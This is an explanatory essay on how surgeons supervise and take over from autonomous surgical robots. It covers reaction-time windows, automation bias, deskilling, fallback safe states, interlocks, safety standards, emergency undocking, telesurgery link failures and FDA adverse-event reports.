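A supervising surgeon can prevent an injury only if she acts before the robot's tool reaches tissue it should not touch. In a takeover, control passes from the robot to a human during a task. Either the robot detects a problem and prompts the surgeon to take over, or she notices the problem first and intervenes unprompted. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in such a takeover.

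### The time a takeover needs

Suppose that the cutting needle of the Johns Hopkins kidney robot leaves its approved path and heads straight for the tumour. Five things have to happen before it gets there:

1. The surgeon notices that something is wrong.
2. She understands what it is.
3. She decides to stop the robot.
4. She operates the stop control.
5. The machine comes to a halt.

She is in time only if

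*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(stop) ≤ *d* / *v*

where *d* is the distance between the tool and the tissue it would harm when the error begins, and *v* is the speed at which the tool approaches that tissue.

The kidney robot cuts at no more than 2 mm per second and aims to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour. Kilmer and colleagues divide that margin by the cutting speed to estimate that the supervisor has about 3 seconds to respond. They did not time anyone responding. The window shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions.

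| Situation | Distance to the tumour | Speed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The needle is where it should be | 6 mm | 2 mm/s | 3.0 s |
| The needle is already 1.6 mm too close | 4.4 mm | 2 mm/s | 2.2 s |
| The needle is at the thinnest point of an average margin | 2.17 mm | 2 mm/s | 1.1 s |
| The needle is where it should be but moves faster | 6 mm | 5 mm/s | 1.2 s |

The second row uses the robot's average error in the phantom tests, although some of those errors left too much tissue rather than too little. The last row uses the robot's speed limit for moving near tissue without touching it. The robot never cuts that fast, but a designer who wanted to shorten the operation might be tempted to let it.

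All four times assume that the needle heads directly for the tumour. If it drifts in at 30 degrees to the tumour's surface, it approaches the surface at half its speed, so the surgeon has twice as long. She may need the extra time, because a slight drift is harder to notice than a sharp turn.

Stopping the arms takes almost none of the time available to intervene. When the supervisor shuts down the program that drives them, the arms stop within 0.008 seconds, and the needle travels less than 0.02 mm in that time. The shutdown does not switch off the cutting current, so the stopped needle could still burn the tissue it touches until an assistant unplugs the tool.

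This leaves nearly all of the 3 seconds for the human steps. But a cut into the tumour is often invisible during surgery, so the takeover condition helps only with errors that show on the screen or set off an alarm.

### How long people take

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* noted in 2022 that studies of surgical automation rarely assessed handover of control, whereas studies of self-driving cars often did. One of the car experiments used a surgeon's console.

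*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) used a da Vinci console fitted with parts of a steering wheel and connected to a driving simulator. The fifteen participants were licensed drivers and were not tested as surgeons. Each went through four scenarios. The car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the driver, with their head outside the console, typed a text message. An alarm then sounded and the car gave up control, 3 seconds before it would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian had stepped into the road in two scenarios, but was on the pavement in the other two, where the alarm was false.

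Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to first move the wheel or pedals in runs without a collision, and 2.82 seconds in runs with one. The kidney robot's needle would cut 5.4 mm in 2.7 seconds. It would stop just short of the tumour if it started from the full 6 mm margin, but would end up 1 mm inside the tumour if it started 1.6 mm too close.

A surgeon already watching the screen should react faster than a driver who has to put down a phone, and pressing a stop control is simpler than steering around a pedestrian. But the drivers had an alarm and knew it was coming. A surgeon without an alarm has to notice the error herself, perhaps after watching the robot work for an hour without making one.

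After stopping the robot, the surgeon may also have to finish the task herself, which could involve changing instruments, finding out how far the robot got and dealing with a half-placed stitch. Levendovics and colleagues cite research in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. That range is probably a better guide than the 2.7 seconds to how long a surgeon would need to resume an operation, though it comes from a much simpler task.

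Takeover time had almost no relation to whether the drivers crashed. Their understanding of the situation seemed to matter more. After each run they answered questions about the cause of the emergency and their surroundings, and in the last two scenarios those with better scores had clearly fewer collisions (correlations of −0.60 and −0.55, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Across all four scenarios, the relation was too weak to rule out chance, and the study had only 15 participants.

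Collisions rose in the second scenario, in which the alarm was false but a car was coming the other way. Most collisions in the experiment were with the kerb. So some drivers crashed while avoiding a danger that did not exist. A surgeon who takes control without knowing why the alarm went off could do similar harm, for example by pulling back an instrument that is holding a vessel closed.

### Attention that fades

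Levendovics and colleagues tested distracted drivers whose car drove itself for no more than a minute at a time. A surgeon's attention may instead fail because nothing happens for a long while. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this problem in 1948 by having people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

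The risk that a surgeon's attention will lapse depends on how the surgeon and the robot divide the work. The kidney robot asked for an approval about every 75 seconds, so its supervisor never had to watch for long without doing something. Kilmer and colleagues did not measure her attention, and she could have begun to approve requests out of habit, but the design at least avoids the long, passive watching of Mackworth's experiment. A phlebotomist who oversees Aletta machines for a whole shift, with few failures and no veins to approve, works in conditions much closer to Mackworth's.

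Experience may not make a supervisor quicker to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novice, intermediate and experienced users watched a robot navigate a map and intervened when they thought it was failing. Expertise had a moderate effect on when they intervened (partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation a factor explains, was 0.10). The robot's situation had a larger effect (0.31). Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while users who knew the robot better gave it more time to recover.

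Waiting does little harm when a robot is stuck near a wall, and it avoids needless interruptions. But when a blade is 6 mm from a tumour, a surgeon who waits two seconds to see whether the robot will correct itself has used most of the time she had to take over. No surgeons took part in this experiment, so it shows only that hospitals should not assume their most experienced supervisors will be the fastest to intervene.

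### Accepting a wrong plan

An attentive surgeon may still approve a bad plan because the robot proposed it. This automation bias is hard to study in operating theatres, since nobody can ethically show a surgeon a wrong plan for a real patient. The best evidence comes from studies of people reading medical images.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, the clearest experiment is one by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and gave them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

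| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. However, the figures somewhat exaggerate the harm, because the comparison is with images on which the radiologists had correct help. Their accuracy with no suggestion would be a fairer baseline.

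*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured a baseline by having participants interpret X-ray images on their own, then again after seeing the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the image areas that contributed to it. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. The gap between correct and wrong feedback was about 18 points, compared with 37 to 60 in the mammogram study.

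The two experiments differ in too many ways to say what caused their different results, but one plausible reason is that the X-ray readers had already committed to an answer. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians make their own assessment in this way before they consult an AI. A surgeon could do this at an approval gate by marking where she would cut before the robot's line appeared on the screen. If the two lines were far apart, she would know to look again. This would slow each approval, and it would help only where she can see enough to draw her own line, which is not the case underneath the kidney tumour.

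Clinicians differ in how much they defer to a machine. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small study in which participants, mostly nurses, judged written cases. They accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting those less on average. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall but more when it was correct. Specialists judging images in their own field may be more confident in their own answers, or may find the advice easier to check.

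It is also uncertain how well these findings apply to a moving instrument. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that the controlled experiments used mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology images, and that no comparable experiment has yet given sonographers wrong advice while they were scanning a patient. An approval gate is fairly similar to these experiments, because the surgeon looks at a still image and accepts or rejects the machine's proposal. The experiments provide little evidence about watching a needle move, which is a different task.

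### Losing the skill to take over

A surgeon who takes over must be able to do the operation herself, but the more reliable the robot is, the less practice she gets to maintain that skill. In a hypothetical case where a surgeon supervised 200 operations a year and had to finish one in 50 by hand, she would operate only four times a year, always when something had gone wrong. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* also argues that the loss of skill is most dangerous when failures are infrequent.

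No trial has followed surgeons who handed their work to a robot, but two recent studies followed doctors who used AI during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. The software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Polish study that prompted concern. In 1,443 examinations done without AI, its 19 endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared the two periods without randomisation, so something else may have changed between them.

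Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

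| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did better with the software and returned to about their earlier level without it. The software made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' performance in any phase.

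The Norwegian trial weakens the case that AI erodes skill but does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced endoscopists, its margin of error still allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

Both studies probably understate how much skill a surgeon could lose by supervising a robot. Endoscopists who use the software still steer the camera, inspect the bowel and remove the polyps themselves, so at most they lose some of the habit of searching, whereas a surgeon who supervises a robot stops operating by hand. This is an inference from the nature of the work, and nobody has measured the effect.

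### Actions too fast to supervise

Some actions are over before a human could respond to them. A laser that reshapes the cornea at 500 pulses a second delivers 100 pulses in the fifth of a second that even a simple human reaction takes. The surgeon can stop the rest of the treatment, but she can't judge a single pulse in time to prevent it. The same is true of the small corrections that any robot makes as it moves. In *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021) put the usual rate of a robot's control system at 100 to 1,000 cycles a second.

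The surgeon then has to supervise before and after the action. Before a laser eye treatment, she can check that she has the right patient and eye, that the prescription in the machine matches her notes, that the cornea is thick enough and that the eye is properly docked. Afterwards she can measure the result and plan further treatment if the correction fell short. She cannot put back tissue that the laser removed, so the checks beforehand have to catch the serious mistakes. During the treatment, automatic devices have to respond to sudden events such as eye movements.

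In these cases the patient may be safer if the human has no control over individual actions. A supervisor who always reacts too late prevents no harm, but can still interrupt a good action at a bad moment. In the invented example from the ethical debate, such a supervisor would cause about 20 injuries. Her presence could also make everyone else think that somebody was in control.

A supervising surgeon might believe that she had taken over in time when the robot's automation had stepped in. In the driving experiment *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, drivers had so little time to take over that the car's automation had to step in on most occasions, yet most of them believed that they had handled the takeover themselves. A surgeon who made that mistake would not learn that she had been too slow, and neither would a hospital that relied on her account.

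The surgeon still chooses the treatment and decides whether to start it. She should also keep a way to stop it for problems that develop over seconds or minutes, such as a patient who becomes unwell. The argument for taking her out of the loop covers only actions where she cannot notice an error and take over in time.

### Ways to give the surgeon more time

**Slower motion near danger.** Halving the kidney robot's cutting speed to 1 mm per second would double the response window to 6 seconds, but the operation would take longer. A designer could limit the delay by slowing the needle only close to the tumour. The robot already slows down in stages, since it may move at 60 mm per second in free space, 5 near tissue and 2 while cutting. Adding a slower stage near the tumour would depend on the software locating the tumour correctly. If a mistaken estimate sends the needle towards the tumour,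 the same estimate will put the slow zone in the wrong place.

An alarm shortens the first step of a takeover, and its design can shorten the later ones. In the driving experiment with coloured displays, a display that turned red cut reaction time by an average of 0.42 seconds compared with the ordinary display. The kidney robot cuts less than 1 mm in that time.

The harder problem is detecting the error soon enough. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) describes software that recognises which movement a surgeon is making with a teleoperated robot, then looks for errors typical of that movement. It scored 0.88 for moving blocks and 0.76 for suturing on a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were right, where 1 is perfect. The average reaction-time windows were 1,693 milliseconds for the blocks and 57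 for suturing. A person might be able to respond usefully in 1.7 seconds but not in 57 milliseconds, so a suturing robot would need a monitor that stopped it automatically. Wrong alarms also matter, as the drivers who hit the kerb showed.

In *At the cutting edge*, Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) argue that surgeons should learn to recognise a robot's errors and take over, and that hospitals should have a protocol for finishing by hand. They offer no data on whether such training works. In the console experiment, drivers understood their surroundings slightly better and had fewer collisions over the four scenarios, but they got no faster. If the same holds for surgeons, training will improve what they do after taking over, but designers should not count on it to make up for a takeover window that is too short.

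The sepsis review suggests training clinicians in simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. Robot makers could do this with existing hydrogel kidneys. Some plans on the screen would lead into the tumour and some approved cuts would go astray, without the surgeon knowing which. These sessions would also provide the missing figures on how many bad plans surgeons reject and how many seconds they need to stop a stray needle.

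Battaglia and colleagues prefer robots that collaborate with the surgeon to robots that replace her. Shared control would keep her attention on the task and her manual skills in practice, though it would relieve her of less work than full automation. They found no study of how full or partial autonomy affected patients' outcomes, so they could not show that collaboration gives better results. A hospital could also have its surgeons do a set number of operations by hand each year, but nobody has established what that number should be.

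**One surgeon per robot.** A supervisor who watches three robots in turn, for 5 seconds each, leaves every robot unwatched for 10 seconds at a time. A needle cutting at 2 mm per second would travel 20 mm in that time. An alarm could call her back, but two robots might need her at once, and she would not have seen what led up to either problem. For a robot that cuts near anything vital, the takeover condition therefore suggests one surgeon who does nothing else. Sharing a supervisor is easier to justify when each robot can make itself safe without her, as Aletta does when the patient moves and the needle detaches.

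## What the robot and the team do when something fails

Aletta can make itself safe because it can withdraw its needle from the patient's arm with little harm. An instrument deep in the abdomen often cannot be withdrawn as safely. Designers therefore prepare fallback layers, responses that take over when the control above them fails or goes outside its limits. Stopping a surgical robot, the most obvious response, can itself injure the patient.

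### Why stopping is not always safe

If a robot fails and its arm locks with the needle halfway through a piece of bowel, the bowel keeps moving with the patient's breathing and can tear against the needle. If the robot has just opened a blood vessel, locking the arm doesn't stop the bleeding and may block the person who could stop it.

A stop that is harmless at first can also become harmful if it lasts. Surgeons who clamp a kidney's blood supply to remove a tumour try to release the clamp within about half an hour. A robot that holds still while engineers look for the fault uses up that time.

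A safe state is one that the robot can enter and hold without adding harm to the patient. Designers have four main options, and each is wrong in some situations.

| Safe state | What the robot does | When it helps | When it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stops and keeps its tools in place | A gripper is keeping a torn vessel closed | A needle is in tissue that moves with breathing |
| Go limp | Stops resisting, so that tissue or a hand can move the tool | The patient coughs with a needle in the liver | A gripper is keeping a torn vessel closed |
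| Withdraw | Backs the tool out | A cutting tip is close to tissue and the team needs room | A gripper still has hold of the bowel |
| Finish the step | Completes the current action, then stops | A clip is half closed on the right artery | The clip is on the wrong duct |

The right choice also depends on what has failed. If the camera fails while a clip is closing on the correct artery, the robot can reasonably finish, because the jaws only have to close, but it can't if the motor that closes them has failed. Two arms may need to be in different states at the same moment. If the Johns Hopkins kidney robot failed in the middle of a cut, the best response would probably be for the vacuum cup to keep holding the tumour while the current to the cutting needle shut off and the needle backed out.

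Both of that robot's stop controls put it in a hold. A hold was enough for a hydrogel kidney on a table, but a patient's kidney moves with each breath. The robot's program already divides the operation into 15 fixed states, so engineers could assign a safe state to each one in advance.

### Cutting the power, stopping the arms and limiting their speed

The lowest fallback layers need the least software, so they can still work when the programs above them have failed. Higher layers need more information and judgement.

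Kilmer and colleagues gave the kidney robot four interlocks, which are hardware or software devices that block an action unless a safety condition holds. At the lowest level, an assistant controls the cutting tool's power cable and a switch on the arms' handheld control panel. Pulling the cable stops the cutting current immediately. The switch blocks all outside commands to the arms, but their motors keep supporting their weight, so the tools stay in place. If an arm lost all power, only its brakes would keep the tool from dropping.

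The next step up is the controller stop, in which the supervisor shuts down the program that drives the arms. A watchdog, a timer that monitors for regular commands, then stops the arms when the commands cease. This stop works at a lower level than the program that runs the operation, so it doesn't have to wait for that program to reach a convenient point. The watchdog should also stop the arms if the arm program crashes.

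The next safeguard is a set of speed limits, which the controller enforces whatever speed the planning software requests. Rotation is capped at 5 degrees per second near or in tissue and 15 in free space. The limits apply equally to good and bad cuts. They also depend on the software correctly identifying the phase of the operation, since the cap on forward speed in free space is 30 times the cap for cutting.

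The fourth interlock is the supervisor's approval of each plan. None of the four limits force. A force limit would do little to restrain an electric needle, but it would matter for a gripper or a retractor.

Only the speed limits work without a person. In the 12 robotic operations on phantoms, nobody had to pull the power cable, and the supervisor used the controller stop once. The trials therefore provide a lot of evidence about the robot's cutting but very little about its emergency controls.

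### Forbidden zones

The simplest forbidden zone stops the tool at the edge, but a moving arm needs some distance to slow down. Engineers can solve this with a *control barrier function*, a rule that tightens as the tool gets closer. If *h* is the distance from the tool to the zone, the rule is

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*

where *k* is a positive number that the designer chooses. In plain terms, the tool may approach at a speed proportional to its remaining distance, and at the edge it may not approach at all. With *k* set at 0.5 per second, a tool 6 mm away could approach at 3 mm per second, and a tool 1 mm away at only 0.5. The kidney robot cuts at 2 mm per second, so this rule would start to slow it 4 mm from the zone. The tool could still move sideways or away. A filter program checks every command against the rule and replaces any that would break it with the closest command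 that would not.

Zhang and colleagues point out that such filters can intervene directly only when their assumptions about the model and feasibility hold. Like a slow zone, a filter protects the wrong tissue if the software has misplaced the tumour. Feasibility means that the arm can make at least one movement that obeys the rule. If a patient coughs and the tissue moves towards the blade faster than the arm can retreat, no such movement exists.

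The kidney robot already checks its planned movements for collisions between its own arms, camera and tools. Kilmer and colleagues say that for keyhole surgery, the planner would also have to distinguish the tissue it should cut from the healthy structures around it, and treat those structures as obstacles with an extra safety margin.

### A humanoid assistant with three automatic layers

In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a mock operating room to test a humanoid robot that fetches and hands over instruments, gauze and other supplies. The robot doesn't operate on the patient, so the main danger is that it will bump into the surgeon.

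While walking, the robot slows down as it nears a protected area around the surgeon and stops at the edge. This rule resembles a control barrier, but a control barrier would make a robot that strayed inside the area leave. Here, the permitted speed at the edge or inside is zero in every direction, so the robot cannot back out by itself.

During a handover, the arm has to come within the surgeon's reach, so a fixed boundary doesn't work. Instead, a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, monitors how close the robot and the surgeon are. If it detects an unexpected approach, the robot stops the handover and moves its arm away. The robot can resume once the model classifies the situation as safe again.

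The last layer is a runtime monitor, which runs separately from the planning program, checks the robot during operation and can override it. It doesn't use the cameras. It stops the robot if a force is abnormal or a joint moves too fast or keeps oscillating. The stop *latches*, so the robot stays still until someone sends a recovery signal after the fault has cleared. Without the latch, a robot that was pressing on someone might stop, detect that the force had dropped and start pressing again.

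When the cameras had a blind spot, the robot responded protectively in two of five trials with the monitor off and in all five with it on. The force-based response took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for the vision-language model, but Jia and colleagues caution that the two times start from different triggers. The force sensor also needs contact to register anything, while a camera can in principle give a warning earlier. Five successes in five trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent, by the formula applied earlier to the two Johns Hopkins robots.

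The humanoid's layers act without waiting for a person, which makes them much faster than most of the kidney robot's interlocks. But automatic stopping suits the humanoid because standing still is nearly always safe for a robot carrying gauze. The same latched stop could tear the bowel if a surgical robot had a needle in the tissue. A surgical robot with an automatic monitor would need a way to select the right safe state.

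### Trying again, and asking for help

When a step fails but nothing dangerous has happened, the robot can make a new plan. Jia and colleagues' humanoid keeps the part of its plan that is still valid and replaces the rest. When someone changed the order of deliveries, replanning this way took 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for a version that replanned every unfinished task. The humanoid completed 13 of 16 trials, and the other version completed 11. These trials tested changed requests, so they are only indirect evidence about recovery from faults.

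A new plan helps only if it deals with the cause of the failure. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without catching a cup. The robot may have had an outdated position for the cup, chosen a bad grip or moved too late. If the position was outdated and the robot does not measure it again, it will probably miss again. In surgery, each further attempt can also bruise or tear the tissue, so designers should limit the number of attempts and have the robot ask for help when it reaches the limit.

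A robot can ask for help only if it detects that something has gone wrong. The kidney robot lost its vacuum grip only on one patient's model, whose tumour had a small tip that the cup could not seal well. Kilmer and colleagues suggest monitoring the vacuum pressure so that the robot can detect a lost grip itself. They also want the robot's program to handle bleeding, which the phantoms could not produce. Until it can, a person would have to notice and deal with any bleeding while the robot waited in a state that left that person room to work.

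### Why the layers must fail independently

Several imperfect layers can give very good protection, provided that they don't all fail together. Suppose a robot has three layers and each misses 1 dangerous fault in 100. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same fault is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three at once. The chance of a complete miss is then at least

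0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. The independent misses add less than one in a million to this, so the shared cause accounts for nearly all the danger. A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 1 in 2,000. Reducing the shared part from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would improve it to about 1 in 10,000. The 5 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows why engineers should look for shared causes before they add more layers.

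A camera is the most obvious shared cause of failure. If one camera supplies both the planner and the monitor, smoke on the lens can make the planner choose a bad cut and stop the monitor from detecting it. The surgeon may be watching the same image. Two programs can also share a power supply, a computer, a badly aligned scan or a set of training examples that left out some kind of tissue. People can fail together too, for example when an alarm elsewhere in the room distracts both the supervisor and the assistant.

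The kidney robot's four interlocks have this weakness, because the error that matters most, a slightly wrong estimate of where a hidden tumour lies, gets past all of them. The supervisor approves the plan because it looks reasonable. The speed limits allow the cut because it is no faster than any other. Neither the supervisor nor the assistant sees a reason to stop the robot.

A second kind of sensor would help, but one that works at that stage is hard to find. Kilmer and colleagues explain that ultrasound cannot pass through the air gaps that cutting leaves, and the light used in fluorescent imaging penetrates only a few millimetres of tissue. Surgeons therefore usually scan once before they start and then rely on what they can see and remember. Jia and colleagues had an easier problem because their monitor could use force and joint sensors, which still worked in the cameras' blind spot.

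### What the safety standards require

International standards cover some of this ground. They are not laws, but manufacturers commonly use them to show regulators that a device is safe.

ISO 14971 sets out how a manufacturer should manage the risks of any medical device. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, estimates and judges each risk, reduces those that are too high and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale. To reduce a risk, it has to consider safer design first, then protective measures such as interlocks and alarms, and finally warnings and training. A company therefore shouldn't rely on telling surgeons to watch for a fault that it could have designed out. The standard also requires the manufacturer to check whether a protective measure creates a new hazard, as a stop control does if it freezes a needle in moving tissue. The manufacturer has to set and justify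 its own limits on acceptable risk, because the standard doesn't specify any.

IEC 80601-2-77 covers the *basic safety* and *essential performance* of robotically assisted surgical equipment. Basic safety is freedom from unacceptable physical hazards, and essential performance is any clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. The standard adds to IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, which requires equipment to stay acceptably safe when a single fault occurs. If a robot's planner and monitor share a camera, losing that camera is a single fault, even though it disables both layers.

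IEC 60601-1-10 covers controllers that measure something in the patient's body and adjust a treatment to keep it on target, such as a pump that changes a drug dose as blood pressure changes. It calls for a defined fallback mode, which the equipment enters when it can no longer control the treatment. A robot that follows moving tissue also works in a closed loop, but the position of a blade is not a physiological measurement, so the standard probably doesn't apply directly to most surgical robots. Its central idea, that the manufacturer must decide in advance what the equipment will do when it fails, still suits them.

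### When the team finishes by hand

The last fallback is conversion, in which the team abandons the robotic procedure and finishes by hand, through keyhole or open surgery. They usually have to undock the robot first, detaching it from the patient and moving it out of the way. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) lists severe bleeding, cardiac or respiratory arrest, airway emergencies and critical equipment failure as possible reasons for urgent undocking, and reports finding no widely adopted standard protocol for it.

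In teleoperated surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and isn't sterile. If something fails, the bedside assistant has to start removing the instruments while the surgeon scrubs. The supervisor of an autonomous robot could stand at the table, already scrubbed, which would save time. But the kidney robot's supervisor worked at a computer, which had the plans and the controller stop.

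Undocking can be quick. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, teams rehearsing a cardiac arrest undocked a da Vinci in 20.8 seconds on average and another robot in 41 seconds. Over three rounds of practice, the average time before they started chest compressions fell from 58 seconds to 32. The da Vinci's faster undocking made no significant difference to that time, so the team's organisation seems to have mattered more than which robot they used.

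*Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a study in which Zattoni and colleagues had a team simulate emergency conversion of a robotic prostate removal 20 times, and the time it took fell by 55 per cent. Most of the errors happened because nobody had set the order of tasks. People also got in each other's way and contaminated sterile equipment. The team responded by defining roles, improving leadership and rearranging the room. Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019) observed in *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* that training for robotic surgery usually leaves out who should do what.

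The layout of the instruments also matters. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes fast undocking as a reported advantage of operating through a single cut between the ribs. With several cuts, the team must remove several access tubes and reposition the patient. However, the evidence for the single-cut technique comes mostly from pioneers and early adopters reviewing their own past cases.

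Deciding when to convert is harder than knowing how to do it. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) describes an operation in which an electronic part failed and the robot reported an unrecoverable error. The surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that held the body cavity open leaked away, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues blame a combination of the failed part, poor training, poor troubleshooting procedures and possibly the surgeon's decision. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, recommends that teams agree on troubleshooting steps beforehand and convert in good time if a system error persists.

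Conversion from an autonomous robot would add a problem that these rehearsals did not include. The supervisor may first have to work out which tissue the robot has cut, what it is holding and whether its last clip closed, whereas a surgeon operating the robot from a console already knows what she has just done.

### When a remote surgeon's connection drops

Remote surgery has the most explicit fallback plans because everyone involved expects the connection to fail eventually. In *The Realization of a Remote Robotic Breast Surgery*, the surgeon operated over a dedicated 5G mobile link. If it failed, the system would switch automatically to a fibre line, and if both failed, the team would pause the operation immediately. A qualified breast surgeon stood scrubbed beside the patient with authority to take over, and instruments for open surgery were in the room.

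After a failure, the local surgeon can sometimes keep using the robot. In the trial reported in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, hospitals put a second console in the patient's operating room so that a local surgeon could take control of the same robotic arms and finish the operation. This would help if the connection were lost, but not if a robotic arm broke.

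A slow connection can be as dangerous as a lost one, since the surgeon reacts to an image that is already out of date. In *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*, the local surgeons were to take control if the delay exceeded 200 milliseconds, in line with Brazilian recommendations. The eye-surgery robot in *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* instead suspended work when the delay reached twice the average measured over 20 connections. A relative limit like this detects a sudden change sooner than a fixed one on a fast connection, but it could be too lenient on a slow one, where a normal delay of 150 milliseconds would put the limit at 300.

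The eye robot also checks the commands it receives. If the data from the surgeon's console would make it move abnormally fast, it halts and waits for the user to confirm. It pauses after a disconnection and resumes only once communication is stable or a local surgeon has taken over.

Backup communications also need to be independent of the main link. *Toward safe clinical deployment of remote robotic surgery in Japan* lists interference, jamming and fake base stations among the threats to a 5G link. Fibre is immune to radio jamming, so it is a better backup for 5G than a second mobile connection. The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* require both teams to include engineers who know the robot, and the two operating rooms to have a separate means of emergency communication, such as mobile phones. If the robot's main link is 5G, the phones should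 preferably use a different network.

These plans have had little testing on patients. In the Brazilian chest surgeons' two operations, the delay never exceeded their 200-millisecond limit, so they acknowledge that they could not test their rules for handing over control. In *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, the bedside surgeon took over one of five operations, a prostate removal, under the protocol. The team attributed no complications to the change.

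All of these teams had a surgeon beside the patient who could finish the operation. This kind of remote surgery can bring a specialist's skill to a hospital that lacks it, but it can't yet serve a hospital with no surgeon. A robot that could finish a step alone while the connection recovered would reduce the number of handovers, but the local surgeon would still have to take over if the connection stayed down.

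### What hospital records show

The largest body of evidence on robot failures comes from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports about medical devices. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily.

Alemzadeh and colleagues used a language-processing program to sort the reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, and checked its results by hand. They found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures over that period. A report does not mean the robot caused the harm. Of the 86 deaths reported up to 2012, the reporters attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery, and nearly a third of the reports gave no cause.

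Some kinds of failure led to conversion far more often than others.

| Malfunction | Reports | Share that ended in conversion |
|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 61.6% |
| Lost or blurred image | 275 | 52.7% |
| Instrument moved or switched without a command, or did not respond | 1,078 | 8.6% |
| Broken or burnt piece fell into the patient | 1,557 | 2.4% |
| Damaged tip cover, or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 1.6% |

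System errors and image problems together made up 7.4 per cent of the events but 59 per cent of the conversions. A system error occurs when the robot's safety mechanisms detect a fault that the robot cannot correct. So in many of these conversions, a lower fallback layer worked and left the team to finish. The conversions after image problems are more worrying for autonomous surgery, because a robot that steers by its camera would lose its guidance just as its supervisor lost her view.

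Unintended operation of instruments is the closest category to an autonomous robot doing something it should not, and those reporting the events linked it to 52 injuries and 2 deaths. The paper's abstract gives its share of all events as 8.6 per cent, but the table in the paper gives 10.1 per cent. The 8.6 seems to be the conversion rate from the same row. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, repeats the abstract's figure and still treats this analysis as the most comprehensive available.

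The database misses most failures. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated 0.46 malfunctions per 100 procedures from the reports, while hospitals that published their own records averaged 3 per 100. The gap is wider for conversions. The database contains 780, or about 1 in 2,200 procedures, while the hospitals converted about 1 in 110 procedures because of a failure.

Trends over time are no more reliable. Reports rose sharply in 2013, after the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables and the news media took an interest in robotic surgery. The rise may therefore reflect changes in reporting more than changes in the robots.

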